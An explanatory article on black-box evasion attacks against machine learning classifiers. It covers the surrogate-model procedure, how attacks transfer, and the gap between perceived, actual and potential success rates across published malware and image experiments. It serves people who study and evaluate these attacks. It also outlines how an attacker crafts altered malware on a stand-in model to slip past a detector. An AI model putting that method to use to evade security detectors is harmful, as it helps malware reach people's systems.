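# Perceived and actual attack success when a black-box evasion attack is tested on a surrogate model

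## What does an attacker learn by testing on a stand-in model?

An evasion attack tries to make a trained machine learning model give a wrong output by changing only its input. Targets include malware detectors, spam filters and face recognition systems. The attacker often cannot see inside the model under attack (the victim) or try inputs on it beforehand, so a common approach is to build a similar model, the surrogate, and test the altered inputs there. The share of attempts that succeed on the surrogate is the attacker's perceived success rate. The share that then succeed on the victim is the actual success rate, which experiments have often found to be much lower.

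### Classifiers and evasion

Most research on the subject concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input one of a fixed set of labels. A malware detector, for example, reads a file and labels it malicious or benign. Its developers train it on files with known labels, adjusting it until its labels largely match the known ones. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 3.2 million files for this purpose. The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it, and as benign if none does in a scan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. Software converts each file into a list of up to 2,568 numbers, called features, which describe properties such as the file's size, the layout of its headers and the text strings inside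 it. Files from the first 52 weeks of collection form the training set and files from the last 12 weeks form the test set, so developers can check the detector on files newer than any in its training data.

If the features serve as coordinates, every file is a point in a space with many dimensions. The trained classifier divides that space into a malicious region and a benign region, separated by a surface called the decision boundary. Many classifiers do this by computing a score, g(x), for a file with features x. In the notation of *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), the label is "legitimate" when g(x) is below zero and "malicious" otherwise, so the boundary lies where g(x) = 0.

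An evasion attack on this detector starts from a malicious file x that the detector flags and looks for an altered version x′ that is equally harmful but lies on the benign side of the boundary, where g(x′) < 0. Experiments limit how much the attacker may change the file with a perturbation budget, d(x, x′) ≤ d_max, where d measures the distance between the two versions. For images, the budget is often a cap on how far each pixel's value may move. Biggio and colleagues worked with PDF files and used counts of structural keywords as features. Removing an element from a PDF can corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so their simulated attacker could only add keywords, and the budget was the number of additions allowed, from 0 to 50.

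Files must meet a further condition that images do not. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) points out that altered malicious code must keep its intrusive function. A change that breaks the program is useless to the attacker, even if it fools the detector. Some experiments set this condition aside. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) change the feature values directly without building a file that has those values, so they describe their results as an upper bound.

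Attacks also differ in what counts as success. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), calls an attack targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do. For a malicious file and a detector with two labels, the two are the same, because the only wrong label is "benign". They differ when a detector also names the malware's family, and Joyce and colleagues count 6,787 families in their data. An attacker who wants to confuse analysts could settle for any wrong family, but one who wants the file to get through needs the label "benign".

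### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the victim, including its architecture and training data, and can therefore compute g(x′) directly and does not need a surrogate. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, treats this situation as unlikely in practice but useful for evaluation, because it gives an upper bound on the damage an attack can do.

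An attacker with query access cannot see inside the victim model but can submit files and read its outputs. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes services that return only a label from those that also return confidence scores for some or all labels. A label alone is still useful, because the attacker can alter a file, see whether the detector flags it, and alter it again. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

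The hardest case for the attacker is a victim that gives no feedback before the real attempt. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who may have no way to query the detector that protects the intended target. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, state the condition strictly, as zero queries to the victim while the attacker generates the inputs. A victim that meets this condition is a hidden victim. The literature uses "black-box" both for query access and for no feedback at all, so a reader cannot tell from the word alone whether the attacker could check the inputs against the victim.

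An attacker may know some things about a victim model without having full access to it. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe partial knowledge and control along four dimensions: the features the attacker knows, the learning algorithm, the training examples, and the features the attacker can change. In their example, a commercial malware detector has a publicly known architecture but private training data. It uses both known features, such as a program's system calls, and undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score. An attacker could copy the architecture and compute the system-call features, but would have to guess at the training data and the reputation scores.

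### The surrogate procedure

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) describes a "classic recipe" for attacking a model without access to it: train a surrogate, craft inputs on it with white-box methods, and use those inputs on the victim. The steps below apply this recipe to the malware detector and include the attacker's own check.

1. The attacker gathers malicious and benign files with known labels, ideally similar to those the victim's developers used. Biggio and colleagues allowed their simulated attacker 100 files, against 500 in the victim's training set.
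2. The attacker trains a surrogate on these files. It can be a different kind of model from the victim. In the experiment by Alevcan and colleagues, the victim was a random forest, which combines the votes of 200 decision trees, and the surrogate was a small neural network. On unaltered test files the random forest was right 88% of the time and the surrogate 74%.
3. The attacker alters malicious files within the budget so that the surrogate's score falls. This is a white-box attack on the surrogate: the attacker knows all its parameters and can calculate which changes lower the score fastest. A neural network suits this step because its score varies smoothly, whereas the output of a random forest moves in jumps and gives no slope to follow.
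4. The attacker runs the altered files through the surrogate and keeps those that come out as benign.
5. The attacker sends the files that are left to the victim.

Both Biggio and colleagues and Alevcan and colleagues trained their surrogates on the victim's own labels, which an attacker facing a hidden victim could not obtain. An influential early study, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), likewise used 800 queries to train surrogates for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Using the victim's labels sometimes makes little difference, as when Biggio and colleagues obtained similar results with the true labels because their victims had labelled almost every file correctly. But when a victim mislabels 12% of files, as the random forest above does, its labels carry information about its particular mistakes, and a surrogate trained on them is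 probably a closer copy than an attacker without queries could make.

The fifth step depends on transfer, which means that an input crafted on the surrogate also fools the victim. The attacker has some reason to hope for this. Papernot and colleagues tested inputs across five kinds of model and a voting ensemble of all five. Inputs crafted on one kind frequently fooled another, though how often varied greatly between pairs. Katzir and Elovici put the share that transferred in earlier studies at around 30 to 70%. One explanation NIST cites is that different models trained for the same task learn decision boundaries that partly coincide.

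Transfer is nevertheless a matter of individual files. Writing f_S for the surrogate's label and f_V for the victim's, Katzir and Elovici count an untargeted transfer when

f_S(x′) ≠ f_S(x) and f_V(x′) ≠ f_V(x).

For a targeted transfer, the two models must also agree on the new label, f_V(x′) = f_S(x′). The original file and the altered one must lie on opposite sides of a boundary in both models. Suppose, for simplicity, that each detector looks only at the number of ordinary document elements in a PDF. The surrogate labels a file benign from 20 elements upward and the victim from 35. If an attacker pads a malicious file from 5 elements to 25, it will pass the surrogate, but the victim will still flag it. Padding to 40 would have worked on both, but the attacker cannot learn from testing on the surrogate that 25 is too few.

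### Why one experiment gives two success rates

Researchers who study these attacks usually train both the surrogate and the victim, craft the altered inputs, and run them through both models, so they know which inputs fooled the victim. The simulated attacker sees only the surrogate's results. If 90 of 100 altered files pass the surrogate but only 40 of those also pass the victim, the attacker counts 90 successes without knowing that 50 of them fail against the victim.

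Suciu and colleagues distinguish "perceived" success, which the attacker observes on the attacker's own classifier, from success on the victim, and they report both. They explain that a surrogate trained on incomplete data may have gaps that the victim does not share, and an attacker who exploits those gaps will overestimate the attack's effect. Researchers can easily blur this distinction in practice. If they use the victim's answers to choose the attack's settings, or to decide when to stop altering a file, they give the simulated attacker feedback that an attacker would never get from a hidden victim.

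### Who relies on the numbers

Criminals test malware before they release it. INCIBE's *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated* describes a service that malware developers used to check whether antivirus programs would detect their files before they deployed them. US authorities, working with Dutch and Finnish partners, seized the site's domain on 27 May 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025). AVCheck only parallels the surrogate procedure, because its users had no model to train. Trained surrogates appear mostly in demonstrations by researchers. In one that NIST lists, a "shadow" model helped to evade Proofpoint's email protection. NIST also describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which the real attackers had used simpler methods, such as cropping or blurring images. On the evidence collected by early 2025, the attacker with a trained surrogate is mainly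 a hypothetical one that evaluators use to represent a capable adversary.

An attacker who tests on a surrogate can use the perceived success rate to help decide whether to attack at all, and an overestimate can be ruinous. Katzir and Elovici give the example of state-sponsored espionage, where preparations can take years and a failed attempt may expose the attackers' identity and the tools they hoped to reuse. They also describe a person trying to get past an airport's face recognition system after practising on a stand-in. Even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable, because the remaining 20% is a chance of detection. Someone who sends malicious files in bulk can tolerate many failures, and may lose more from a surrogate that is too strict, by discarding files that would have evaded the victim model.

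Evaluators, who may be academic researchers or a company's own testers, instead try to estimate how exposed a system is to outsiders. They exaggerate the threat if they report success on the surrogate as though it were success on the victim, and they may miss a real weakness if they take failure on one surrogate as proof that an attack does not work.

Defenders act on these estimates. Biggio and colleagues simulated attacks so that a designer could choose among classifiers by comparing how they degrade. An inflated estimate can lead a defender to add protection the system does not need, such as adversarial training. This method adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data and, according to NIST, usually reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary inputs. An estimate that is too low gives a defender false confidence. NIST describes a history of developers testing defences against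 weak attackers and stronger attacks later breaking them. One study circumvented 13 such defences. A defender who owns the victim can also look for the worst case directly with a white-box test. The surrogate experiment has the narrower purpose of measuring how well an outsider's attack would work and how accurately the outsider could predict the result.

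## What are the perceived, actual and potential success rates?

An attacker who has tested a batch of inputs on a surrogate can send only the ones that passed, or can send all of them. The choice affects how many succeed on the victim, so a single experiment can yield two different success rates on the victim as well as one on the surrogate. Suciu and colleagues give each of the three a name:

- The perceived success rate, P, is the share of attempts that succeed on the attacker's own model.
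- The actual success rate, A, is the share that succeed on the victim when the attacker launches only the attempts that succeeded on the surrogate.
- The potential success rate, Q, is the share that would succeed on the victim if the attacker launched every attempt.

To write these as formulas, number the attempts from 1 to N. Let s_i be 1 if attempt i succeeds on the surrogate and 0 if it fails, and let v_i record the result on the victim in the same way. Then

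P = (1/N) Σ s_i, A = (1/N) Σ s_i v_i, Q = (1/N) Σ v_i.

The product s_i v_i equals 1 only when the attempt succeeds on both models. All three sums run over the same N attempts, so an attempt the attacker discards still counts in the denominator of A but adds nothing to the numerator. Success must also be defined the same way for both models. In a targeted attack, for example, s_i and v_i each equal 1 only if the model outputs the wrong label the attacker chose.

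### Why the denominator is all attempts

The figures that Suciu and colleagues report show that the actual rate is not the share of launched attempts that succeed, although its verbal definition could be read that way. They give all three rates only for StingRay, a poisoning attack, which tampers with a model's training data and does not change the input at test time. Their figures therefore serve here only to show the arithmetic and are not evidence about how well evasion attacks transfer.

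In the simulation, the attacker wants an Android malware detector to accept one particular malicious app. The attacker crafts benign apps in the hope that the detector's developers will train on them, but first adds them to a surrogate's training data. If the surrogate still flags the malicious app, the attacker abandons the attempt. One attempt is a set of crafted apps aimed at one malicious app. Suciu and colleagues ran 1,717 attempts under each of 11 assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls.

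One of these assumptions is that the attacker has full knowledge of the victim's features, its learning algorithm and all 85,148 of its training apps. The surrogate is then effectively a copy of the victim, so an attempt that works on one works on the other. The perceived, actual and potential rates are all 50%. Every launched attempt succeeded, so the actual rate would be 100% if it were a share of launched attempts.

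The other results also suggest that the actual rate is a share of all attempts. Suciu and colleagues report 11 rows for the malware detector and 11 for an image classifier, and in none of the 22 does the actual rate exceed the potential rate. This must be true if both rates are shares of all attempts. If the actual rate were a share of launched attempts, success on the surrogate would never have made success on the victim more likely than average, even for an attacker who knew almost everything about the victim.

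An attacker with full knowledge does not always produce an exact copy of the target model. For the image classifier, the full-knowledge attack had a perceived success rate of 78%, an actual rate of 70% and a potential rate of 74%. Suciu and colleagues traced the differences to their training software, which processed the examples in a varying order and so produced slightly different models from the same information.

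### The four possible outcomes of an attempt

Each attempt either succeeds or fails on the surrogate, and either succeeds or fails on the victim. The three rates are enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Succeeds on victim | Fails on victim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on surrogate | A | P − A | P |
| Fails on surrogate | Q − A | 1 − P − Q + A | 1 − P |
| Total | Q | 1 − Q | 1 |

The top left cell is the actual rate, A, and subtracting it from its row and column totals gives the neighbouring cells. P − A is the share of attempts that the attacker launches expecting success but that fail. Q − A is the share that the attacker discards although they would have worked. The attacker sees only the right-hand column and cannot tell how either figure in it splits between success and failure on the victim.

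Two rows from the malware experiment, 79/3/5 and 38/35/48, show how differently the table can fill up. The entries are attempts out of every 100:

| Outcome | Attacker knows 20% of the features (79/3/5) | Attacker does not know the training settings (38/35/48) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on both models | 3 | 35 |
| Succeeds on the surrogate only | 76 | 3 |
| Succeeds on the victim only | 2 | 13 |
| Fails on both | 19 | 49 |

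In the first case, the attacker could use only 109,066 of the detector's 545,333 features, and the surrogate resembled the victim very poorly. For every 100 attempts, the attacker perceived 79 successes, of which 3 were real. Over all 1,717 attempts, that is roughly 1,360 perceived successes and about 50 real ones.

In the second case, the attacker knew that the model was a linear support vector machine, which separates malicious from benign apps with a flat boundary, but did not know the settings used to train it and used a default instead. Of the 38 perceived successes, 35 also succeeded on the victim. The attacker's more serious mistake was discarding 13 attempts that would have worked, out of the 62 perceived as failures. Suciu and colleagues noted when presenting the work that some attacks perceived as failures on the surrogate succeed on the victim.

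If the result on the surrogate carried no information about the victim, the two results would be independent and A would equal P × Q. In the second case, P × Q is about 18%, roughly half the observed 35%, so the surrogate test was informative. Of the attempts that passed it, 92% worked on the victim, compared with 21% of those that failed it. In the first case, P × Q is about 4%, slightly above the observed 3%. About 4% of the attempts that passed the surrogate test worked on the victim, compared with about 10% of those that failed it. The 10% figure rests on a small, rounded number, but the attacker clearly gained nothing by filtering.

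Whether filtering is worthwhile also depends on how much a failure would hurt the attacker. With perceived, actual and potential success rates of 38%, 35% and 48%, an attacker who sends every sample succeeds 48% of the time. Sending only the samples that passed the surrogate raises this to 92%, but loses 13 of the 48 successes per 100 samples. The airport traveller that Katzir and Elovici describe would want the filter, while a bulk sender of malicious files would do better without it.

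### Finding the actual rate when a paper omits it

Many studies report how often an attack succeeds on the surrogate and how often it succeeds on the victim, but not how often it succeeds on both. Suciu and colleagues themselves give only the perceived and potential rates for their evasion attack on an image classifier. The actual rate can't be calculated exactly from these two rates, but the two-by-two table limits the range of values it could take.

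No cell of the table can be negative. Since P − A and Q − A must be at least zero, A can be no larger than the smaller of P and Q. Since 1 − P − Q + A must also be at least zero, A can be no smaller than P + Q − 1. Together:

max(0, P + Q − 1) ≤ A ≤ min(P, Q).

One of the evasion results is 99/10, from 100 attempts. The formula gives an actual rate between 9% and 10%. Only one attempt failed on the surrogate, so at least nine of the ten that succeeded on the victim must be among the 99 that the attacker would have sent.

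The limits are wider for another result in the same series, 80/34, where the actual rate could be anywhere from 14% to 34%. The limits can be checked against the poisoning figures, where the actual rate is known. For 79 and 5, the two figures alone place the actual rate between 0 and 5%, and it is 3%. For 38 and 48, the range is 0 to 38%, which is so wide that it is almost useless, and the actual rate is 35%.

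The two limits differ by the smallest of P, Q, 1 − P and 1 − Q. The range is therefore narrow when either rate is close to 0 or 100%, and widest when both are 50%, where A could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Published evasion experiments often use strong attacks that fool the surrogate nearly every time, so the omission does little harm in those cases.

The limits hold only if both rates describe the same attempts. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) defines one success rate over the surrogate's test set and another over the victim's. If the two sets contain different images, the reader cannot calculate the overlap or build the table.

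### The loose use of "actual"

Authors often call any success rate on the victim the "actual" rate, whether or not the simulated attacker discarded the attempts that failed on the surrogate. For example, Suciu and colleagues write of their evasion experiments that "the actual SR [success rate] is very low", but the figures they are discussing are potential rates. In the presentation of the work, they define the success rate as the percentage of attacks that succeed on the victim, but don't say whether the attacker launched all of them.

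The potential rate exceeds the actual rate by Q − A, the share of attempts that fail on the surrogate but would succeed on the victim. This share is at most 1 − P, the share of all attempts that fail on the surrogate. When the attack fools the surrogate 99% of the time, confusing the two rates therefore causes an error of at most one percentage point. When P is 38%, the error could be as large as 62 points, and in the malware example it is 13.

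### Can the surrogate underestimate the victim?

The answer depends on which victim rate is meant. The perceived rate can never be lower than the actual rate, because every actual success is also a perceived one. An attacker who sends only what passed the surrogate may therefore have fewer successes than the surrogate test indicated, but cannot have more.

The potential rate can be higher or lower than the perceived rate. In the malware experiment, the perceived rate is 74 percentage points higher than the potential rate when the attacker knows 20% of the features. It is 10 points lower when the attacker lacks only the training settings, so the surrogate makes the attack look weaker than it is. A claim that a surrogate experiment understated a threat therefore refers to the potential rate.

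The drop from surrogate to victim, P − Q, is the figure a reader is most likely to compute from a published table, but it can also mislead. It equals (P − A) − (Q − A), so false perceived successes cancel out real opportunities the attacker missed. Suciu and colleagues report perceived, actual and potential success rates of 42/33/42 for an attacker who trains the surrogate with a different learning algorithm. The drop is zero, although the surrogate is wrong about 18 of every 100 attempts. Nine appear to succeed but fail on the victim, and the attacker discards another nine that would have succeeded.

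Some authors measure success as a different kind of drop. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) subtracts the victim's accuracy on attacked inputs from its accuracy on unaltered ones. If a victim labels 90% of images correctly before the attack and 60% afterwards, success is 30 percentage points, even though the victim now mislabels 40% of the images. The calculation leaves out the attack's success rate on the surrogate, so the result doesn't show how much success the attacker expected.

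Relative and absolute drops are also easy to confuse. Suciu and colleagues state in their presentation that assuming an attacker can change every feature overestimates practical success by 36%. That is the relative drop from 50% to 32%, and the absolute drop is 18 percentage points.

### The transfer rate and other denominators

Much of the literature divides by something other than all attempts. The most common alternative is the transfer rate, T, which is the share of surrogate successes that also succeed on the victim:

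T = A / P, and so A = P × T.

*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) calls this ratio the fooling rate and describes it as the most popular measure of transferability. (The survey writes it as Q/P, but its Q is the number of inputs that fool both models, which corresponds to A here.) The same attempts can produce very different headline figures under the different conventions:

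| Figure | Formula | 79/3/5 | 38/35/48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived rate | P | 79% | 38% |
| Potential rate | Q | 5% | 48% |
| Actual rate | A | 3% | 35% |
| Transfer rate | A / P | 4% | 92% |
| Drop from surrogate to victim | P − Q | 74 points | −10 points |

A paper could thus describe the second attack as 35%, 48% or 92% successful against the victim, and each figure would be correct under its own definition. The transfer rate is the right one for an attacker who has an input that passed the surrogate and wants to know the chance that it will work on the victim, but it does not show how often the attacker will obtain such an input. In the poisoning experiment on the image classifier, an attacker with limited knowledge of the features had rates of 87/63/67, which gives a transfer rate of 72%. That is well below the second attack's 92%, although the poisoning attack's actual rate is much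 higher, at 63% against 35%.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) reported both kinds of figure for the same attacks in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They altered 1,000 images using a source model (the surrogate) and ran the results through a target model (the victim). To compute the transfer rate, they kept only the images that the surrogate had labelled correctly before the change and incorrectly after it. They compare this to an attacker who "prefilters" the images. An appendix gives the victim's error rate on all the altered images, which corresponds to an attacker who uses them all.

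The two measures do not differ in a consistent direction. For a pair of models with the same design but different random starting values, Kurakin and colleagues found the following:

| Attack | Victim's error rate on all altered images | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, which changes the image in a single step | 52% | 56% |
| Iterative least-likely class method, which takes many small steps towards the label that the surrogate considers least likely | 32% | 13% |

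The single-step attack fooled the surrogate on only about two thirds of the images, so dropping the failures raised the rate. The iterative attack fooled the surrogate almost every time, so there were hardly any failures to drop. The fall from 32% to 13% must therefore come from the other part of the filter, which removes images that the surrogate mislabelled before the attack. Models of this design mislabel about 22% of unaltered images, and the victim probably mislabels many of the same ones.

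Because the transfer rate is a ratio, it can also change when the perceived rate barely does. When Kurakin and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 8 to 16 steps of pixel brightness, surrogate successes rose by less than 1% and the number that transferred rose by more than 20%. An attacker who watched only the surrogate would have seen almost no benefit.

Other authors keep all inputs in the denominator and count those that fool both models. For each input, Katzir and Elovici calculate the share of 100 victims that it fools, as judged by their condition for transfer, whereas A is the share of inputs that fool one victim. All the inputs in their experiments had already fooled the surrogate, so P is 100% and the actual, potential and transfer rates are equal. A reader has to multiply such a figure by 0.6 to get the actual rate for an attacker who succeeds on the surrogate only 60%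 of the time.

*TRS* (2021), a study of how to make groups of models resist transfer, also counts joint successes, but only on inputs that both models originally label correctly. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on transfer, objects that a joint rate depends on the accuracy of the two models and on how well the attack works on the surrogate, so it does not allow a fair comparison of transfer between settings. The thesis therefore divides by the number of surrogate successes, counting only inputs that both models first labelled correctly. The objection is sound for comparing pairs of models, but it has less force for estimating a threat, because an attack that rarely works even on the surrogate will rarely produce anything that the attacker is willing to send.

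*Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) reports both the victim's overall error rate and the share of surrogate successes that transfer to the victim, and does the same for targeted attacks.

The name a paper gives to a success rate does not reliably show which of these rates it measured. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), "success rate" means success on the surrogate, which is the perceived rate, and "transferability" means the victim's error rate on all the crafted inputs, which is the potential rate. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* defines its "transfer success rate" without using success on the surrogate, so it is not A / P, although the name suggests it.

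Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses it for the victim's error rate on the altered inputs. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) uses it for the share of all images on which the victim's label changes, and *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) counts only manipulated images that the victim had detected before the attack. None of the three definitions requires the input to succeed on the surrogate first, so they are all versions of the potential rate, which applies to an attacker who sends every input to the victim. The actual rate for an attacker who tests on the surrogate first could be lower.

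## How large is the gap in experiments?

In published experiments, the attack success rate has been 0 to more than 90 percentage points higher on the surrogate than on the victim. Much of this variation comes from how the surrogate differs from the victim, so the most useful experiments change one difference at a time and measure both success rates.

### Four kinds of missing knowledge

Suciu and colleagues ran such a series on a classifier of handwritten digits. Their victim was a small convolutional network, a neural network that scans an image for local patterns, and it labelled 98.95% of validation images correctly. The images came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. The attack was the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack that calculates which pixels push a model most strongly towards a chosen wrong digit and changes only those.

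The series had 11 experiments of 100 attempts each. One gave the attacker full knowledge of the victim. The other ten weakened the attacker along one of four dimensions, whose initials give the researchers' FAIL model its name:

- Features: the researchers cropped a border of three or six pixels from the attacker's images, much as an attacker might not know how wide a view a car's camera takes in. The attacker trained the surrogate and crafted inputs on the cropped images, and the researchers put the border back before testing the inputs on the victim.
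- Algorithm: one surrogate had one hidden layer fewer than the victim, and another had half as many neurons in its fully connected layers.
- Instances, or training examples: the attacker had either 70% of the victim's 50,000 training images, or 80% of them together with other images of the same kind.
- Leverage, or the part of the input that the attacker can change: the researchers discarded any change to a border of the image, as might happen if a watermark protected that region.

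The table gives the perceived and potential rates, with the range in which the unreported actual rate must lie.

| Dimension | What the attacker had | Perceived | Potential | Possible actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None restricted | Full knowledge | 80% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Features | Middle 62% of the pixels | 86% | 7% | 0–7% |
| Features | Middle 32% of the pixels | 67% | 3% | 0–3% |
| Algorithm | A shallower network | 99% | 10% | 9–10% |
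| Algorithm | A narrower network | 82% | 20% | 2–20% |
| Instances | 70% of the training images | 93% | 18% | 11–18% |
| Instances | 80% plus others, 45,000 in all | 90% | 18% | 8–18% |
| Instances | 80% plus others, 50,000 in all | 96% | 19% | 15–19% |
| Leverage | Changes kept in 62% of the image | 80% | 80% | 60–80% |
| Leverage | Changes kept in 41% of the image | 80% | 34% | 14–34% |
| Leverage | Changes kept in 18% of the image | 80% | 4% | 0–4% |

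(The paper's text describes 32% and 62% as the shares of pixels that cropping removed. But a three-pixel border takes up 38% of a 28 × 28 image and a six-pixel border 67%, so the percentages must be the shares that remained.)

In the seven experiments where the surrogate differed from the victim in its features, algorithm or training images, perceived success was between 67% and 99%, but potential success never exceeded 20%. In six of the seven, perceived success was also higher than the 80% that the fully informed attacker saw, so a high success rate on the surrogate did not indicate that the surrogate was a good one.

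In the leverage experiments, the perceived rate stays at 80%, the same as with full knowledge. This suggests that the attacker tested the inputs on a copy of the victim before the researchers discarded any changes. If so, the gap came entirely from the discarded changes, not from a difference between the surrogate and the victim. An attacker who knew which region the victim protected could have discarded the same changes before testing and seen the low rate in advance.

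The feature and leverage experiments both include a three-pixel border. The potential rate stayed at 80% when the attacker could not change the border, but fell to 7% when the attacker did not know about it. The outermost pixels of MNIST images are nearly always blank, so the attacker lost little information by not seeing them. Most of the fall is more likely due to this attacker having to train a separate network.

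The series lacks the experiment that would settle the point, which is a test on a surrogate with the victim's features, architecture and training images but trained from a different random start. Kurakin and colleagues tested two image classifiers that differed only in their random start, and just 13% of their iterative attack's successes transferred. Retraining alone might therefore account for much of the drop that seems, in the digit experiments, to come from missing images or a different architecture.

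The samples are also small. With 100 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 6 to 17% for a rate of 10%, and roughly 13 to 29% for a rate of 20%. Suciu and colleagues identify secret features as the most effective obstacle to the attacker. The lowest rates are consistent with this, but the 7% for the mildly cropped images is statistically hard to distinguish from the 10% for the shallower network. All the experiments use one dataset, one victim architecture and one attack. They are good evidence that a surrogate can severely mislead an attacker, but much weaker evidence about which kind of ignorance harms the attacker most.

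### Why earlier experiments found more transfer

Suciu and colleagues say their results contradict *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a "limited impact" on transfer. In that study, a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84% of the crafted inputs. Against a digit classifier that the researchers trained themselves, the potential rate was 76% for a surrogate with the victim's own architecture and between 43% and 66% for eight surrogates with other architectures. The loss of 10 to 32 points from using a different architecture is not negligible, but even the worst of these surrogates did twice as well as the best separately trained one in the FAIL experiments.

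Suciu and colleagues attribute the earlier study's high rates to the surrogate's training data. The attacker in that study generated new images to trace where the model's output was changing and obtained the victim's label for each. Suciu and colleagues argue that this made the surrogate a closer copy of the victim, and that the high rates therefore do not apply to a hidden victim.

The victim's labels cannot be the whole explanation, because attacks can transfer well without them. Papernot and colleagues split the MNIST training images into five non-overlapping sets of 10,000 and trained one neural network on each, using the dataset's own labels. Inputs crafted on one network fooled another at least 49% of the time. For logistic regression, a much simpler type of model, the figure was above 94%. The surrogates' training data had less in common with their victims' than in any of the FAIL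 experiments, yet the attacks transferred far better.

The experiments also differed in how much the attacker changed each image. The original JSMA stops as soon as the surrogate outputs the chosen digit. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* also tested JSMA, but made it continue until it had altered a fixed share of the pixels. When that share was 7%, the victim mislabelled an average of 15% of the inputs, close to what Suciu and colleagues found. When it was 29%, the victim mislabelled 56%. The single-step attack behind the 84% result could shift every pixel by 30% of the full brightness range. In a further test of that attack, on a locally trained victim, transfer rose from 22% to 85% when the allowed shift was increased from a quarter of the range to half.

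The studies probably also measured success differently. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* counted any wrong label from the victim as a success, while Suciu and colleagues describe JSMA as a targeted attack. Larger changes and a looser test of success could explain the disagreement at least as well as the training data does. No experiment has varied these factors separately on the same pair of models, so how much each contributes is unknown.

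Even the study known for high transfer contains large gaps. On a set of 43 types of traffic sign, its attack fooled each of three surrogates more than 98% of the time and the victim 64 to 69% of the time. The gap became extreme when the researchers protected a digit classifier with adversarial training:

| Largest change used in the victim's training | Perceived | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Half the size of the attacker's changes | 95% | 39% |
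| Same size as the attacker's changes | 94% | 1% |

The surrogate in this test learned from the protected victim's labels but did not acquire the victim's resistance to the attack. The attacker's results on the surrogate were almost identical in the two cases, so the attacker could not tell from them that the attack would nearly always fail against the victim in one case.

Papernot and colleagues also tested attacks across different types of model. A support vector machine mislabelled 91% of inputs crafted on a logistic regression model, and a decision tree mislabelled 87% of them. The neural network was much harder to fool, mislabelling from below 1% to 38% of inputs depending on the model used to craft them. The lowest rates should be read with some caution, because the attack on decision trees changed inputs only about a tenth as much as the attacks on the other models did.

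### Different data, class balance and architecture

The FAIL experiments gave the attacker most of the victim's training images or images just like them. A real attacker would usually have to collect a dataset independently. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger experiment on this problem. DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, meaning the proportion of each class in the training data. The surrogate and victim can match or differ on each, which gives eight cases.

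The researchers used three image classification tasks, which were telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected 10,000 images through Bing and another 10,000 through Google. They then trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet and VGG) at four levels of class balance, from equal classes to a 20/80 split, for a total of 72 models. Each model served as both surrogate and victim for all the models on the same task. Seven of the attacks used a model to calculate changes to an image, and six were simple edits, such as blurring the image or covering part of it with a black square. Each set of attacked images was made from 300 images that the surrogate had classified correctly before they were altered, so its ordinary mistakes did not count as attack successes. The study ran 12,960 tests in all.

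Architecture made the clearest difference. Attacks worked much better in the four cases where surrogate and victim shared an architecture, even if their data came from different search engines. Alecci and colleagues call the calculated attacks "almost unsuccessful" where the architectures differed, and in those cases the attacker sometimes gained nothing from having a surrogate. They compared every calculated attack with every simple edit, which gave 336 comparisons per task. The edit did better in 79 comparisons for bicycles and motorbikes, 81 for cats and dogs, and 101 for men and women. Most of these wins occurred where the architectures differed.

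Transfer also depended on the task. Attacks transferred poorly between models that distinguished bicycles from motorbikes almost perfectly, and well between models that distinguished men from women less accurately. In four of the eight cases for men and women, the strongest attack succeeded nearly every time. Alecci and colleagues suggest that less accurate models are easier targets. This finding is tentative because it rests on only three tasks, but if it holds, experiments on easy datasets such as MNIST may underestimate how well attacks transfer on harder problems.

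The effect of class balance depended on which class the attacker started from. In the men and women task, a victim trained on a 20/80 split was easy to fool with images from the rarer class, whatever the surrogate's balance, but it was extremely hard to pass off an image from the common class as the rare one. An average over both classes would hide this difference. For a malware detector trained mostly on benign files, malicious files would be the rarer class, so the attacker would have the easier task.

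The evidence on data sources is less satisfactory. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained victims with attacks in the opposite direction. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison can only show whether one is harder than the other, not how much a mismatch lowers the success rate. The result is also unclear. They write that the two distributions of success rates almost overlap for cats and dogs and differ somewhat for men and women, but then report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs.

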